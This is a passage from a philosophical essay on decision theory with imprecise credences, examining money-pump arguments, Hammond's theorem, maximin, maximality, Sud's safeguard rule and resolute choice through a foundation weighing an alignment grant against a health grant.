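Suppose a foundation has set aside money for the alignment grant from the two-grant case, whose expected value ranges from −5 to 12.5 across the representor. An intermediary offers to swap it for a near-term health grant worth exactly 2 under every function. Since 2 lies inside the alignment grant's range, maximality permits the swap. The intermediary then offers to swap the health grant for the original alignment grant minus a fee of 1. The reduced grant is worth between −6 and 11.5, which also includes 2, so maximality permits the second swap. If the foundation accepts both, it ends up with its original grant minus 1, which is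 worse under every function than refusing both swaps.

No exact credence would make both swaps reasonable. If p is the credence that the programme does net harm, the alignment grant is worth 15 − 25p. Swapping it for the health grant makes sense only if p is at least 52%, and swapping back and paying the fee makes sense only if p is at most 48%.

The pump works because making one of two incomparable options slightly worse, like making it slightly better, doesn't make them comparable. Gustafsson calls an option a souring of another if it is certainly worse in one respect and otherwise the same. Unlike the pump, the small-improvement test involves no loss, and it doesn't alone show that anything is wrong with incomparability. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) concludes that such tests need not reveal a problem for rational choice.

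The foundation's loss is also of a different kind from the one in Elga's case. Someone who refuses both of Elga's bets misses a certain gain, while the foundation pays for something it already had. Gustafsson thinks this difference matters. He imagines an endless series of offers. Each one adds to your money, but if you accept them all, you must give everything back and pay a penalty. If you want more money, you have to stop somewhere, and wherever you stop, you forgo a sure gain. So forgoing a sure gain can't always be a sign of irrationality, though he thinks paying for what you could have kept for free is.

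### Why this pump is weaker than the original

The first money pump works against an agent with cyclic preferences. In a story from 1955 that Gustafsson retells, a new professor prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, the associate post to an assistant professorship at $6,000, and the assistant post to the full professorship. The dean charges him $20 for each swap to a contract he prefers. After three swaps he has his original contract back and is $60 poorer.

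A professor who looks ahead can stop partway through, but Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, give a version of the pump that works on him too. The dean first offers to leave him alone with the full professorship for $20. If he refuses, the dean will offer him the associate post for free, and if he refuses that, the assistant post. The professor can see that he would take the assistant post over the full professorship at the last offer, and that he would therefore accept the associate post before then. So his choice is between the associate post and the full professorship minus $20. He prefers the latter, so he pays, as his preferences require.

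The foundation's preferences don't require either swap. It may keep the alignment grant or stop at the health grant, and either way the intermediary earns nothing. Gustafsson calls such a pump non-forcing and concedes that it is an implausible way to exploit anyone. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* describes the sure loss in such cases as "merely permissible". Unlike the professor, who can't avoid the loss without changing his preferences, the foundation can avoid it by turning down one offer, so it is harder to blame the foundation's preferences for the loss.

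### How Gustafsson tries to close the gap

Gustafsson first argues for a principle of caution, Minimal Unidimensional Precaution, and then uses it to build a pump that requires the foundation to pay. Suppose someone can either take X now or move on to a choice between Y and a souring of X. Under the principle, they must take X unless they prefer Y to the soured X. The foundation doesn't prefer the health grant to the reduced alignment grant, so it must refuse the first swap.

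He derives Precaution from four other principles.

| Principle | Gustafsson's formulation | What follows for the two swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Irrationality of Single Sourings | If someone who knows the whole problem passes up X for a choice between Y and a souring of X, then going on to take the souring "violates a requirement of rationality" | Making both swaps is irrational |
| Rational Decomposition | If an agent whose credences and preferences are not irrational makes an irrational sequence of choices, "some of those choices are rationally prohibited" | At least one swap is irrational |
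| Decision-Tree Separability | Whether an option is rational "does not depend on other parts of the decision tree" than those one can still reach | Swapping back isn't irrational, so giving up the alignment grant was |
| Future-Choice Independence | Whether an option is rational now does not depend on "what would in fact be chosen at later choice nodes" | Giving up the alignment grant is irrational even if the foundation then keeps the health grant |

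Precaution protects the foundation from the simple pump by ruling out the first swap, but it makes the foundation vulnerable to a longer one. Suppose the intermediary announces that it will make up to four offers and stop as soon as the foundation accepts one. If the foundation refuses them all, it keeps the alignment grant and pays nothing.

| Offer | What the foundation gets by accepting | Value | What may happen if it refuses |
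|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alignment grant minus 1 | −6 to 11.5 | It ends with the alignment grant minus 2, or with the health grant |
| 2 | Alignment grant minus 2 | −7 to 10.5 | It ends with the health grant |
| 3 | Health grant | 2 | It ends with the health grant minus 1, or with the full alignment grant |
| 4 | Health grant minus 1 | 1 | It keeps the full alignment grant |

The foundation reasons backwards from Offer 4, where it may choose either way because 1 lies inside the alignment grant's range. Refusing Offer 3 might therefore leave it with the reduced health grant, and can't lead to anything it prefers to the full health grant, so Precaution requires it to accept Offer 3. This means that at Offer 2 it would be choosing between the alignment grant minus 2 and the health grant, and it may take either. Refusing Offer 1 might therefore leave it with the alignment grant minus 2, and can't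 lead to anything it prefers to the alignment grant minus 1. Precaution requires it to accept Offer 1, so it pays a fee of 1 for a grant it could have kept for free.

Gustafsson shows that this backward reasoning works if the foundation is rational, and expects to remain so, at every point it can reach without an irrational choice. He doesn't need to assume that the foundation would still trust its own judgement after making an irrational choice.

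Two further principles are needed to conclude from the payment that the foundation's preferences are irrational. According to the Principle of Unexploitability, a rational person who knows what offers are coming doesn't end up with a souring of what they would have had by refusing them all. According to the Principle of Preferential Invulnerability, if some possible situation forces people with certain preferences to violate a requirement of rationality, those preferences are irrational in every situation. The foundation's preferences would therefore be irrational even if it never met such an intermediary.

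### Do the principles hold up?

Gustafsson also assumes that if two options stay incomparable when some cost is added to one, they also stay incomparable when some cost is added to the other. This seems harmless here, since the alignment grant and the health grant stay incomparable when a fee is added to either one. The four principles behind Precaution need more scrutiny, because the foundation could follow maximality and look ahead without following Precaution.

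In the two-swap case, suppose the foundation thinks that after the first swap it would be equally likely to keep the health grant or swap back. On the function where the alignment grant is worth −5, the first swap is then worth −2, the average of 2 and −6. That is better than −5, so maximality permits the swap. Maximality also permits refusing Offer 1 in the longer pump. If the foundation thinks it is equally likely to accept or refuse Offer 2, then on the same function refusing Offer 1 is worth −2.5 and accepting it is worth −6. Precaution rules out both the first swap and the refusal because it treats the health grant as no improvement, even though it is a large improvement on some functions in the representor. So the longer pump forces the foundation to pay only if the four principles are true.

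The Irrationality of Single Sourings covers more than paying for what one already has. In the longer pump, Gustafsson needs it to show that the foundation would be irrational to refuse the health grant at Offer 3 and then accept the reduced one at Offer 4. But the foundation never had the health grant, so it would only miss out on a better version of the grant it accepts. The principle therefore counts missing a sure gain as irrational, at least when there are only two choices to make. Gustafsson can consistently say this, because his example of a blameless missed gain involves infinitely many offers. But his argument then needs a premise much like Elga's, so starting from exploitation has less of an advantage than it seemed to.

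In defence of Rational Decomposition, Gustafsson asks how a sequence could be irrational if the agent did nothing irrational at any moment during it. A requirement on sequences that never forbade a particular choice couldn't steer anyone away from completing a bad sequence. Włodek Rabinowicz proposes a counterexample in which an agent's incomplete preferences consist of several complete rankings. One ranking supports giving up the original option and another supports accepting the soured one, but every ranking counts against doing both. Gustafsson replies that the agent in the example makes each choice in isolation, and that even an amended version doesn't explain how the agent is supposed to avoid the bad sequence.

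Others deny that irrationality must show up in a single choice. Thoma describes Chrisoula Andreou's proposal that rational requirements apply directly to series of choices, and that one of them is not to end up in a worse category than one could have, barring unexpected developments. Thoma notes that this is revisionary, since many decision theorists think all constraints of rationality apply at a single time. Still, the foundation could use Andreou's requirement. After giving up the alignment grant, it would know that taking the reduced one completes a series it should avoid, and could decline it. Gustafsson would defend Decomposition by answering that the final choice is then irrational, but in that case separability fails.

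Future-Choice Independence is plausible when the foundation can't tell what it will do next, but much less so when it is certain that it will keep the health grant, perhaps because it always settles such cases in favour of health. The first swap then doesn't seem reckless, yet it is still irrational according to Gustafsson's argument. He accepts that this is puzzling. He suggests that we tacitly assume it would be irrational for the foundation to break its own rule later, an assumption that contradicts separability. In his earlier *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016), he held instead that the first swap is irrational only if one goes on to take the soured option.

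### Hammond's theorem

Peter Hammond reached a stronger conclusion in 1988 without relying on anyone's reaction to a bad trade. He considered rules that pick out the acceptable options at every choice point of every finite decision tree. A tree can contain choices, chance events with known probabilities, and uncertain events for which nobody supplies a probability. Grilo (2026), in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, gives a summary, which Hammond approved, with five conditions on such a rule:

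- Consequentialism: if two trees make the same consequences achievable, acceptable behaviour leads to the same consequences in both, however differently the trees are shaped.
- Consistency: if one treats the part of a tree that still lies ahead as a separate problem, the rule recommends the same options as it did within the whole tree.
- Unrestricted domain: the rule applies to every finite tree that one could build from the given consequences.
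- Continuity: a small change in the probabilities never makes an acceptable option abruptly unacceptable.
- State-independence: if the state of the world makes no difference to what one receives, it makes no difference to one's choice.

A rule meets the first three conditions if and only if it amounts to following preferences that are complete and transitive and that satisfy independence and a version of the sure-thing principle. Independence means that mixing two prospects with the same third prospect, in the same proportion, never reverses their ranking. The version of the sure-thing principle lets an agent ignore states in which two options have the same outcome. Adding continuity yields expected utility maximisation. Adding state-independence, with some technical assumptions about the range of consequences, also yields exact probabilities for the uncertain events.

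The probabilities come from the agent's choices. Choices between lotteries with known odds fix a scale of utility. Choices between options whose outcomes depend on uncertain events then fix a weight for each state, which measures how much an extra unit of utility in that state counts. A state's probability is its weight divided by the total. For example, if the weight is 3 for the state in which the alignment programme does net harm and 7 for the state in which it doesn't, the agent's probability of harm is 3/10. Since the choices fix the ratio of the weights, each state has a single probability rather than a range.

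In *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (2022), which he regards as an advance on the 1988 paper, Hammond derives completeness from a definition of preference before he considers any sequence of choices. He assumes that in any finite set of feasible consequences at least one isn't regrettable, and quotes Kenneth Arrow: "Abstention from a decision cannot exist." He then defines one consequence as weakly preferred to another if it isn't regrettable when those two are the only ones available. They can't both be regrettable, so at least one is always weakly preferred to the other, as completeness requires.

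That looks too easy, because someone who finds two options incomparable still ends up with one of them. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) notes that people have often defended completeness by pointing out that "people, in the end, make choices", but lists Leonard Savage and Robert Aumann among those who deny that rationality requires completeness. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) argues against combining incomplete preferences with independence, using an argument that needs no sequence of choices. It also contrasts revealed preferences with psychological ones, which are naturally taken to be incomplete. If Hammond's rule counts both the alignment grant and the health grant as acceptable, the theorem treats them as equally good, whether or not the foundation thinks they are.

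DiGiovanni objected on these grounds in a comment on Grilo's post. In his view, the theorem shows only that we can represent someone's behaviour as if they had complete preferences, while his own argument is about how people should compare options when they decide. Grilo agreed with this reading.

DiGiovanni is right about completeness, but the theorem is still a problem for someone who follows maximality. If the foundation is offered the alignment grant, the reduced alignment grant and the health grant all at once, it may take the alignment grant or the health grant, but not the reduced grant. The two swaps can lead to the same three results, so under consequentialism, acceptable choices should again never lead to the reduced grant. But under consistency, the decision whether to swap back is a separate choice between only the health grant and the reduced grant, and maximality permits either.

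So the foundation's behaviour violates Hammond's conditions, and we can't represent it in the way the theorem describes. If we treated the health grant as exactly as good as each version of the alignment grant, transitivity would make the two versions equally good, but the foundation prefers the one without the fee. The foundation has this problem as long as it applies maximality afresh to each choice, whereas an agent who merely feels unable to compare options, but always acts as if it had an exact probability, avoids it.

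### Should past options affect the next choice?

Gustafsson and Hammond both assume that the decision about swapping back can be treated as a new problem. Elga assumes something similar when he objects that the bettor has no reason to care whether Bet A came before Bet B. All three rely on decision-tree separability, the principle that what is rational at a choice point depends only on what can still happen, not on how the agent got there.

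The best argument for separability is that nobody can change the past. Two foundations might each hold the health grant, have the same representor and receive the same offer of a reduced alignment grant, though one gave up the full alignment grant this morning and the other never had it. If accepting would be irrational only for the first, that must be because of an option neither can now choose. Gustafsson compares giving weight to that option to refusing to write off a sunk cost.

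Mark Machina gives an example that seems to be a counterexample to this. A mother with one indivisible treat is indifferent between giving it to Abigail and to Benjamin, but would rather toss a coin than simply choose. Abigail wins the toss, and the mother now prefers to give her the treat. The mother's preference seems to depend on the past chance that Benjamin would get it. Gustafsson replies that the mother cares about fairness, so Abigail getting the treat fairly is a different outcome from Abigail getting it unfairly. On this view, anything about the past that matters belongs in the description of the outcome.

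The foundation might then say it cares about not having paid for something it could have kept for free. Gustafsson says it would be irrational to care about this for its own sake, because the chance to keep the grant for free has already gone. He acknowledges that this is a substantive restriction on what people may care about and goes beyond purely formal decision theory. The restriction is reasonable, but it means separability isn't simply a matter of logic.

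The best argument against separability is that the pump switches between two standards of success. We can see the foundation's loss as a failure only if we judge the result by the options it had at the start, when it could have kept the full grant, but we can excuse the choice to swap back only if we consider just the options that remain. Johanna Thoma makes this kind of objection to money-pump arguments, claiming that neither standard supports all their assumptions. Gustafsson answers that we can adopt both. The two never conflict for someone who maximises expected utility, and if other preferences force a person to violate one, that shows those preferences are irrational.

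This answer works less well against incomparability than against cyclic preferences. After the first swap, the foundation can satisfy both standards by keeping the health grant, which is no worse than either the full alignment grant it started with or the reduced one it could take now. Taking the reduced grant would violate the standard that compares the result with the starting grant. So if we adopt both standards, the foundation shouldn't swap back, even though separability implies that swapping back isn't irrational. By the same reasoning, it could refuse all four offers in the longer pump and keep the alignment grant.

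A related dispute concerns independence, one of the properties that Hammond derives. People who violate the corresponding requirement on preferences do badly by their own standards in some sequences of choices. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) argues that if their attitudes to uncertain prospects are among the things they ultimately care about, this bad result doesn't show that they were irrational.

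When someone prefers one of the remaining options, choosing on the basis of past options instead means acting against that preference, and separability rightly rules this out. The foundation has no such preference when the intermediary offers it the reduced grant, so it can keep the health grant because it remembers what it gave up, without choosing anything it considers worse. Gustafsson still thinks that a lost option is no reason to choose one way or the other. But the foundation's present preferences don't determine which grant to choose either, so it isn't clear why using its memory would be irrational.

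## Does looking ahead to one's later choices avoid the loss?

In the two-grant case, the board turns down Grant A as if its afternoon decision about Grant B were irrelevant. But it has read both proposals, so in the morning it can ask what it will do in the afternoon. Sophisticated choice means predicting one's later choices and taking them into account when choosing now. The usual method is backward induction. The board works out what it would choose in the afternoon after each possible morning decision, then treats the results as consequences of the morning decision.

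If the board can avoid the loss by looking ahead to its later choices, it can keep its range of credences. The rule the board follows determines whether looking ahead avoids the loss.

### Foresight under maximin expected utility

A board that follows maximin expected utility will refuse either grant if it considers that grant alone, because each grant's lowest expected value is below 0. But its evaluation of the afternoon grant can change when it takes into account what it did in the morning.

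| After the morning decision to | Approving Grant B gives | Refusing Grant B gives | Choice under maximin | Choice under maximality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve Grant A | 5 for certain | −5 to 12.5 | Approve | Either |
| Refuse Grant A | −7.5 to 10 | 0 for certain | Refuse | Either |

Under maximin, the board will approve Grant B if it has approved Grant A, because a certain 5 is better than a minimum of −5. If it has refused Grant A, it will also refuse Grant B, because 0 is better than a minimum of −7.5. The board can foresee these later choices in the morning, so it values approving Grant A at 5 and refusing it at 0. It therefore approves both grants and gets 5 units for certain.

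Elga conceded the point in his 2012 correction, writing that maximin "escapes the criticisms" in his original paper. He thanks Teddy Seidenfeld for raising closely related points by email, and credits Sahlin and Weirich's *Unsharp sharpness* with independently explaining the mistake.

Mahtani explains why maximin doesn't violate decision-tree separability, even though the board's verdict on Grant B depends on what it did about Grant A. The earlier decision changes which results are still open to the board. If it approved Grant A, it can use Grant B to remove the risk it has taken on, but if it refused Grant A, approving Grant B would mean taking on a new risk. A board that has refused Grant A also treats Grant B exactly as it would if nobody had ever proposed Grant A, which is what Elga asks for.

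Chandler proves that maximin never leads the board to refuse both grants, whatever its range of credences, so the result doesn't depend on the range from 10% to 80%. If the lowest credence that the programme does net harm is above 40%, Grant B is worth making on its own, so a board that refused Grant A would then approve Grant B. If the lowest credence is 40% or less, the lowest expected value of refusing Grant A is at most 0 and the lowest expected value of approving it is at least 5, so the board approves Grant A.

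Chandler's proof assumes that the board knows its own credences, expects them to stay the same, expects to remember the morning's decision and is certain that it will choose rationally in the afternoon. Without that last assumption, the result can fail. If the board expected to refuse Grant B in the afternoon whatever happened, the lowest value of approving Grant A would be −5, and under maximin the board would refuse Grant A too.

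Mahtani doubts that people with imprecise credences can usually predict their own later choices. Suppose someone has no clear view about whether it will rain in London on a distant date, and is offered a ticket for 45 cents that pays $1 if it does. They might buy it or not on a whim, like someone guessing whether a jar contains at least 150 sweets. If their choices are this unstable, they can't predict what they will do about the second bet. Mahtani thinks such instability is typical of imprecise credences, so she rejects the appeal to foresight even for maximin. Her objection is strong if maximin is meant to describe ordinary people, but weaker for a foundation with a written policy of choosing by the worst case, because its board can predict its choices from the policy.

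Another problem with maximin is that it gives every option a single score, so it ranks all of them. Bradley (2019), in *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories*, calls this "too precise", because imprecise credences were partly meant to let people suspend judgement about which option is better. Someone who is clueless about alignment work and adopts maximin no longer treats funding it and not funding it as incomparable.

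Foresight also doesn't protect a maximin agent in every sequence of choices. In the two-grant case, the board learns nothing between its decisions, so the scores of the four possible results stay the same, but they can change when new evidence arrives partway through. Huntley and Troffaes (2011), in *Normal form backward induction for decision trees with coherent lower previsions*, note that backward induction with maximin can then select a plan inferior to another available plan. Elga mentions the related problem that maximin sometimes requires an agent to pay to avoid relevant information.

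### Why maximality leaves the board unable to predict itself

Maximality permits the board either to approve or to reject Grant B in the afternoon, whatever it did in the morning. If p is again the credence that the programme does net harm, approving Grant B changes the expected value by 25p − 10 in either case, which is positive on some of the board's credence functions and negative on others. The board therefore can't predict its afternoon choice from its credences and decision rule alone.

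The board could still think it is 50% likely to approve Grant B in the afternoon, whatever it does about Grant A. On the function where p is 80%, approving Grant A is then worth 0, the average of 5 and −5, and refusing it is worth 5, the average of 10 and 0. So the board may refuse Grant A in the morning and then refuse Grant B in the afternoon. Chandler uses an example of this kind to prove that maximality permits the dominated sequence even for an agent who looks ahead and meets all the conditions he sets.

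The 50% figure isn't essential. Let d be the amount by which approving Grant A raises the probability that the board later approves Grant B. The advantage of approving Grant A over refusing it is then

(15 − 25p) + d(25p − 10).

If d is 0, the second term is zero, so the board is again evaluating Grant A on its own. Approving Grant A is better across the whole range only if d is more than 0.5. So foresight makes Grant A required under maximality only when the board thinks approving it would make approval of Grant B much more likely.

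Nothing about the case supports that belief, since approving Grant B adds the same expected value after either morning decision. Under a principle of indifference, the board might treat both afternoon votes as equally likely, which makes d equal to 0. The board could instead have imprecise credences about its own vote, but Grant A stays optional if d is 0.5 or below on any of them. An argument that the board must approve Grant A needs some principle besides maximality.

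Backward induction does work for maximality in one sense. The board can list whole plans, discard those that fail at a later decision, and compare the rest at the start. Huntley and Troffaes prove that this always selects the same plans as comparing every plan at the start. Here it leaves three plans and discards the plan of refusing both grants. But if the board picks the plan of refusing Grant A and approving Grant B, maximality will also permit it to refuse Grant B in the afternoon.

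In *Subtree perfectness, backward induction, and normal-extensive form equivalence*, Huntley and Troffaes (2011) separate these two ways of solving a decision problem, specifying every action in advance and deciding at each point when the agent gets there. They show that the plans chosen at the start match the choices the agent would make at each later point, in every decision tree, only if the agent's rule ranks all options completely and meets some other conditions. Maximality doesn't rank all options completely, so the list of acceptable plans helps only a board that will follow through on the plan it picks.

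### Approving the first grant as a safeguard

If the board can't predict or control its afternoon vote, it can still prevent that vote from doing damage by approving Grant A first. It will then end up with either both grants or Grant A alone, and both results are acceptable. If it refuses Grant A, it might end up with nothing.

Sud (2013), in *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, turns this reasoning into a rule with two conditions. First, a permissible action must belong to some sequence, starting now, that is best under at least one function in the representor. Second, the agent must not choose an action that could lead, through later permissible choices, to an unacceptable sequence if another action would guarantee an acceptable one. Sud's imagined bettor describes accepting the first bet as "the safest thing to do". In the two-grant case, the second condition makes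 Grant A compulsory.

Under Sud's rule, an agent considers only present and future choices, so the rule respects separability. It also leaves a single bet optional whenever the functions differ on whether to take it. It therefore meets Elga's demand for a rule that is neither too permissive nor too strict.

It also avoids the fee in the previous section's money pumps. The foundation would refuse the first of the two swaps, to avoid the risk of swapping back for a fee. In Gustafsson's longer pump, the foundation would turn down the first two offers, because each is worse under every function than the full alignment grant, which it can still keep by refusing everything. It would then take the health grant at the third offer and never pay the fee.

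Grant A can be optional when it is the only proposal and compulsory when Grant B will follow, even though the board's credences are the same in both cases. Similarly, someone may reasonably refuse an umbrella on its own but have to take it if they are about to walk in the rain. An obvious complaint is that imprecise credences were supposed to leave Grant A optional, and Elga himself says that it is very much in the spirit of such credences for a whole range of bets to be optional. But a bet that is optional on its own need not stay optional when other choices follow it. The board also remains free to decide either way about Grant B.

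However, requiring the board to approve Grant A prevents it from ending up with Grant B alone, a result maximality would permit if the board chose among all four options at once. Sud's rule also ignores how likely the bad sequence is. Suppose the board is 99% sure that it would approve Grant B after refusing Grant A. On the function where p is 80%, refusing Grant A is then worth 9.9, while approving it can't be worth more than 5. The rule still requires the board to approve Grant A, because of the 1% chance that it would otherwise refuse both grants.

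Sud defends this caution by comparing it to a principle in game theory against weakly dominated strategies, which never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse. He acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect. If the board is going to approve Grant B, refusing Grant A might well turn out better than approving it. Approving Grant A guarantees an acceptable sequence, but not necessarily an outcome at least as good as refusing it would. Sud doesn't insist that his rule is correct, and he is unsure how it should treat someone who already knows what they will do later. If the board is certain to approve Grant B, requiring it to approve Grant A as well seems harsh.

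Bradley finds a different problem using Ellsberg's urn. Suppose someone bets on red over black for one draw, returns the ball, and then bets on "black or yellow" over "red or yellow" for another. That pair of bets isn't uniquely best under any function in the representor, and with a small bonus on black, it isn't even tied for best under any of them. So Sud's rule, unlike maximin, can't justify a stable preference for known odds, although that preference is one of the usual reasons for introducing imprecise credences.

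### Does it matter which grant comes first?

If the board considers Grant B in the morning and Grant A in the afternoon, the safeguard reasoning makes Grant B compulsory and leaves Grant A optional. So whether the board must fund the alignment programme depends on the order in which it considers the grants, even though its evidence about the programme is the same either way. Sud notes that some people object to this, but he does not object to it himself.

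On Sud's rule, the board approves Grant A only to protect itself against its own later vote, not because it judges that the programme probably helps. The dependence on order is therefore less damaging than it would be if approval expressed that judgement, though self-protection is still an odd reason to fund something. A board that dislikes this reason can decide on both grants at the same meeting, where maximality needs no safeguard. Under maximin the order makes no difference, since the board approves both grants either way.

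The result also depends on who makes the second decision. Suppose another foundation, with the same aims and credences, decides on Grant B. Under Sud's rule, agents consider only their own later choices, so the first foundation may refuse Grant A, the second may refuse Grant B, and the world loses 5 units for certain. Sud accepts such results because refusing both bets no longer seems irrational when a different person decides on each one. That may be right for bettors, but it is less convincing for impartial altruists, who aren't supposed to care which foundation does the good.

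### When no first choice is safe

Sud proves that his rule always leads to an acceptable sequence in a finite series of choices, each between two bets on the same proposition, but the guarantee doesn't extend much further. He describes a game show in which a contestant picks one of Doors 1 to 3, then one of Doors 4 to 6, and receives the total. The contestant's credence in some proposition covers the whole range from 0 to 1. Each cell gives the total first if the proposition is true, then if it is false.

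| | Door 4 | Door 5 | Door 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | $13 / $1 | $5 / $9 | $11 / $7 |
| Door 2 | $9 / $6 | $1 / $14 | $7 / $12 |
| Door 3 | $12 / $3 | $4 / $11 | $10 / $9 |

At the second stage, maximality permits any door. Opening Door 5 after Door 1 or Door 3 is worse in both cases than opening Door 2 and then Door 6. Opening Door 2 and then Door 4 is worse in both cases than opening Door 1 and then Door 6. So whichever door the contestant opens first, a permissible second choice can complete a dominated sequence.

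A simpler example, which Sud credits to Bradley, has only two options at each stage. Suppose a donor will add 1 unit of value to either the alignment grant or the health grant from the previous section, and the foundation must choose which grant to top up before it chooses which to make. If it tops up the alignment grant, maximality still permits it to make the health grant, which is then worth 2 when it could have been worth 3. If it tops up the health grant, maximality still permits it to make the alignment grant without the extra unit. The foundation can foresee both mistakes, but each first choice leaves one of them permissible.

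A foundation that follows maximin would top up the health grant and then make it, because 3 is the highest minimum it can get. Foresight therefore prevents the loss here, as in the two-grant case, and does so whenever the foundation learns nothing between its choices. Under maximality, foresight alone doesn't rule out the loss even in the two-grant case. Adding Sud's safeguard rules out the loss in that case but not in the top-up case, where the foundation can be sure of avoiding it only if its first decision influences its second.

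## Can an agent avoid the loss by sticking to a plan or remembering past choices?

A first decision can influence a second if both belong to the same plan. Resolute choice means adopting the best plan at the start and carrying it out even when deciding afresh would permit a different action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), David Gauthier and Edward McClennen, who developed the idea, hold that a rational person reasons in whatever way best serves their concerns. This includes keeping to some plans even when another action would serve those concerns better.

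In the two-grant case, a resolute board would compare whole plans in the morning. In the table, p is again the credence that the alignment programme does net harm.

| Plan | Expected value | Best when p is |
|---|---|---|
| Fund only Grant A | 15 − 25p | below 0.4 |
| Fund both | 5 | between 0.4 and 0.6 |
| Fund only Grant B | 25p − 10 | above 0.6 |
| Fund neither | 0 | never |

Maximality permits the first three plans, and a resolute board adopts one of them and keeps to it. If the board plans to fund only Grant B, for example, it turns down Grant A in the morning and approves Grant B in the afternoon.

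Planning works in several cases where looking ahead was not enough. Under Sud's safeguard, the board had to approve whichever grant came first. A resolute board can fund Grant B alone in either order. In the top-up case, it can plan to top up the health grant and then make that grant. In the game show, every first door was risky, but six of the nine pairs of doors are acceptable, and a resolute contestant can choose one of those pairs and open the second door as planned. The board also keeps its full range of credences, so it gives the donor who calls at lunchtime the same opinion whatever it did that morning.

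Elga discusses a version of this idea called the planning proposal. He credits it to Tom Dougherty, who described it without endorsing it. Elga rejects the proposal even though it gives the verdicts he asked for. Under it, someone who refuses Bet A must then accept Bet B, while someone offered only Bet B has no plan to keep.

### Sally's two situations

Elga imagines Sally, who cares only about money and has a wide range of credences about rain. In one situation, she has refused Bet A and must decide about Bet B. In the other, Bet B is the only bet on offer. Each choice about Bet B has the same monetary consequences in both situations, and Sally knows what they are. Her beliefs about rain are also the same. Since the situations are alike in everything she cares about, Elga concludes that rationality can't require different things of her. But under the planning proposal, she may refuse Bet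 B only if she hasn't already refused Bet A.

One could answer that the situations differ because refusing Bet B would break a plan in only one of them. Elga replies that if Sally minds breaking plans, perhaps because it makes her feel guilty, then she cares about something besides money, and the example has changed. If she doesn't mind, it is mysterious why the plan should count against refusing. He finds a rational requirement not to break plans about as plausible as one not to break mirrors.

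He makes the same objection to the sequence proposal, which permits refusing either bet but forbids refusing both. The proposal still treats Sally's two situations differently. Refusing Bet B is a permissible action in each, but a perfectly rational person must also avoid impermissible series of actions, and refusing Bet B completes one only if she has already refused Bet A.

The objection relies on decision-tree separability, which here means that Sally's earlier refusal can't affect what rationality requires of her now. Separability conflicts with the combination of two other claims, that refusing both bets is irrational and that each bet is optional on its own. Elga keeps separability and the irrationality of refusing both bets, and gives up imprecise credences to avoid the claim that each bet is optional. Anyone who defends these proposals has to reject separability instead. Elga's alternative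 also has a drawback, since it requires an exact credence about the contents of the stranger's bag.

The comparison with mirrors also leaves out a benefit of keeping plans. Never breaking mirrors does nothing for someone who has no feelings about mirrors, but Sally cares about $5, and always keeping plans of this kind would prevent her from missing the certain $5 by refusing both bets. Elga could reply that this gives her a reason to become a person who keeps plans, but no reason to accept Bet B once she has refused Bet A, because by then the certain $5 is out of reach.

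### Is keeping to a plan rule-worship?

In 1956, J. J. C. Smart accused some utilitarians of rule-worship. They recommend a rule because following it usually does the most good, and then follow it even when breaking it would do more. Michael Bratman adapted the charge to resolute choice in 1992, and Elga finds the result convincing. If people should have plans because plans help them get what they want, it is odd to insist on a plan when it doesn't help.

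Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle shows how serious the charge can be. A billionaire will pay you $1 million if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you ill for a day. By the afternoon, whether you get the money is already settled, so drinking the toxin will only make you ill. Gauthier and McClennen think that if you did well to adopt the plan to drink it, rationality requires you to drink it. Some philosophers find this completely counterintuitive.

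The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from John Broome that is closer to the two-grant case than the toxin puzzle is. God tells Abraham to sacrifice his son Isaac on a mountain. Suppose that obeying God and saving Isaac are incomparable, so Abraham may set out. At the foot of the mountain, he may also turn back, since saving Isaac is still incomparable with obeying. But turning back then is definitely worse than never having set out, because he has already damaged his son's trust. Abraham could have avoided that result by sticking to either plan, staying home or making the sacrifice. Unlike someone in the toxin puzzle, he would never have had to do something he considered worse than the alternative.

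The board is in the same position after it refuses Grant A, because it has no preference for refusing Grant B. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who studies artificial agents with incomplete preferences, points out that in such cases the plan only has to break a tie. If the board learns nothing new along the way, this is true of every plan that maximality permits at the start. If a later step of the plan led to a worse result than another the board could still reach, the better result would also have been available in the morning, and maximality would have ruled out the plan.

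Agents with cyclic preferences can't defend resolute choice in this way. Whichever contract the professor from the earlier money pump plans to keep, he will have to turn down one he prefers. Smart's utilitarians also give up something better for the sake of a rule, but the board doesn't, so I think the charge of rule-worship fails against it. Bratman himself thinks there is rational pressure to keep to a plan as long as there is no problem with it.

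However, the reply doesn't fully answer the Sally objection. Elga asks why Sally must accept Bet B, and the reply only explains why she may. If she can ignore the tie-breaker, she can still refuse both bets. A foundation that only wants to avoid the loss can adopt a policy of keeping its plans. But a philosopher who wants to show that refusing both bets is irrational also has to defend a requirement to keep the plan, or a requirement on the whole series of choices.

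Another answer is that adopting a plan changes what the agent prefers. In later work, Bratman suggests that when rationality calls for keeping a plan against one's present preferences, there may be rational pressure to change those preferences. In *To Have One's Cake and Eat It, Too* (1995), Rabinowicz argues that an agent can both look ahead and adjust its preferences to the plan it has chosen, provided we reject separability. He calls this wise choice. If a wise board expects in the morning that planning to fund only Grant B will make it prefer Grant B by the afternoon, it can safely refuse Grant A. If it doubts this, it can approve Grant A as a safeguard.

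On this account, Sally's two situations are no longer alike, because she prefers to accept Bet B in only one of them. Elga could object that her preference changed even though she learned nothing about money or rain. That change is less troubling than the one the narrowing proposal required, which was a change in her opinion about the rain without evidence. But a foundation couldn't claim that its new preference reflects which grant does more good. By DiGiovanni's standard, it would still have no impartial justification for ranking Grant B above doing nothing.

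### Remembering what one has turned down

The sequence proposal doesn't require a plan. Elga adapted it from a suggestion by Caspar Hare and a rule that Brian Weatherson calls Caprice. In Mahtani's formulation, a single function in the agent's representor must support every choice in the series. No function supports refusing both grants, so the board may not refuse both. It can make its first decision without settling the second, but the first limits what it may choose in the second.

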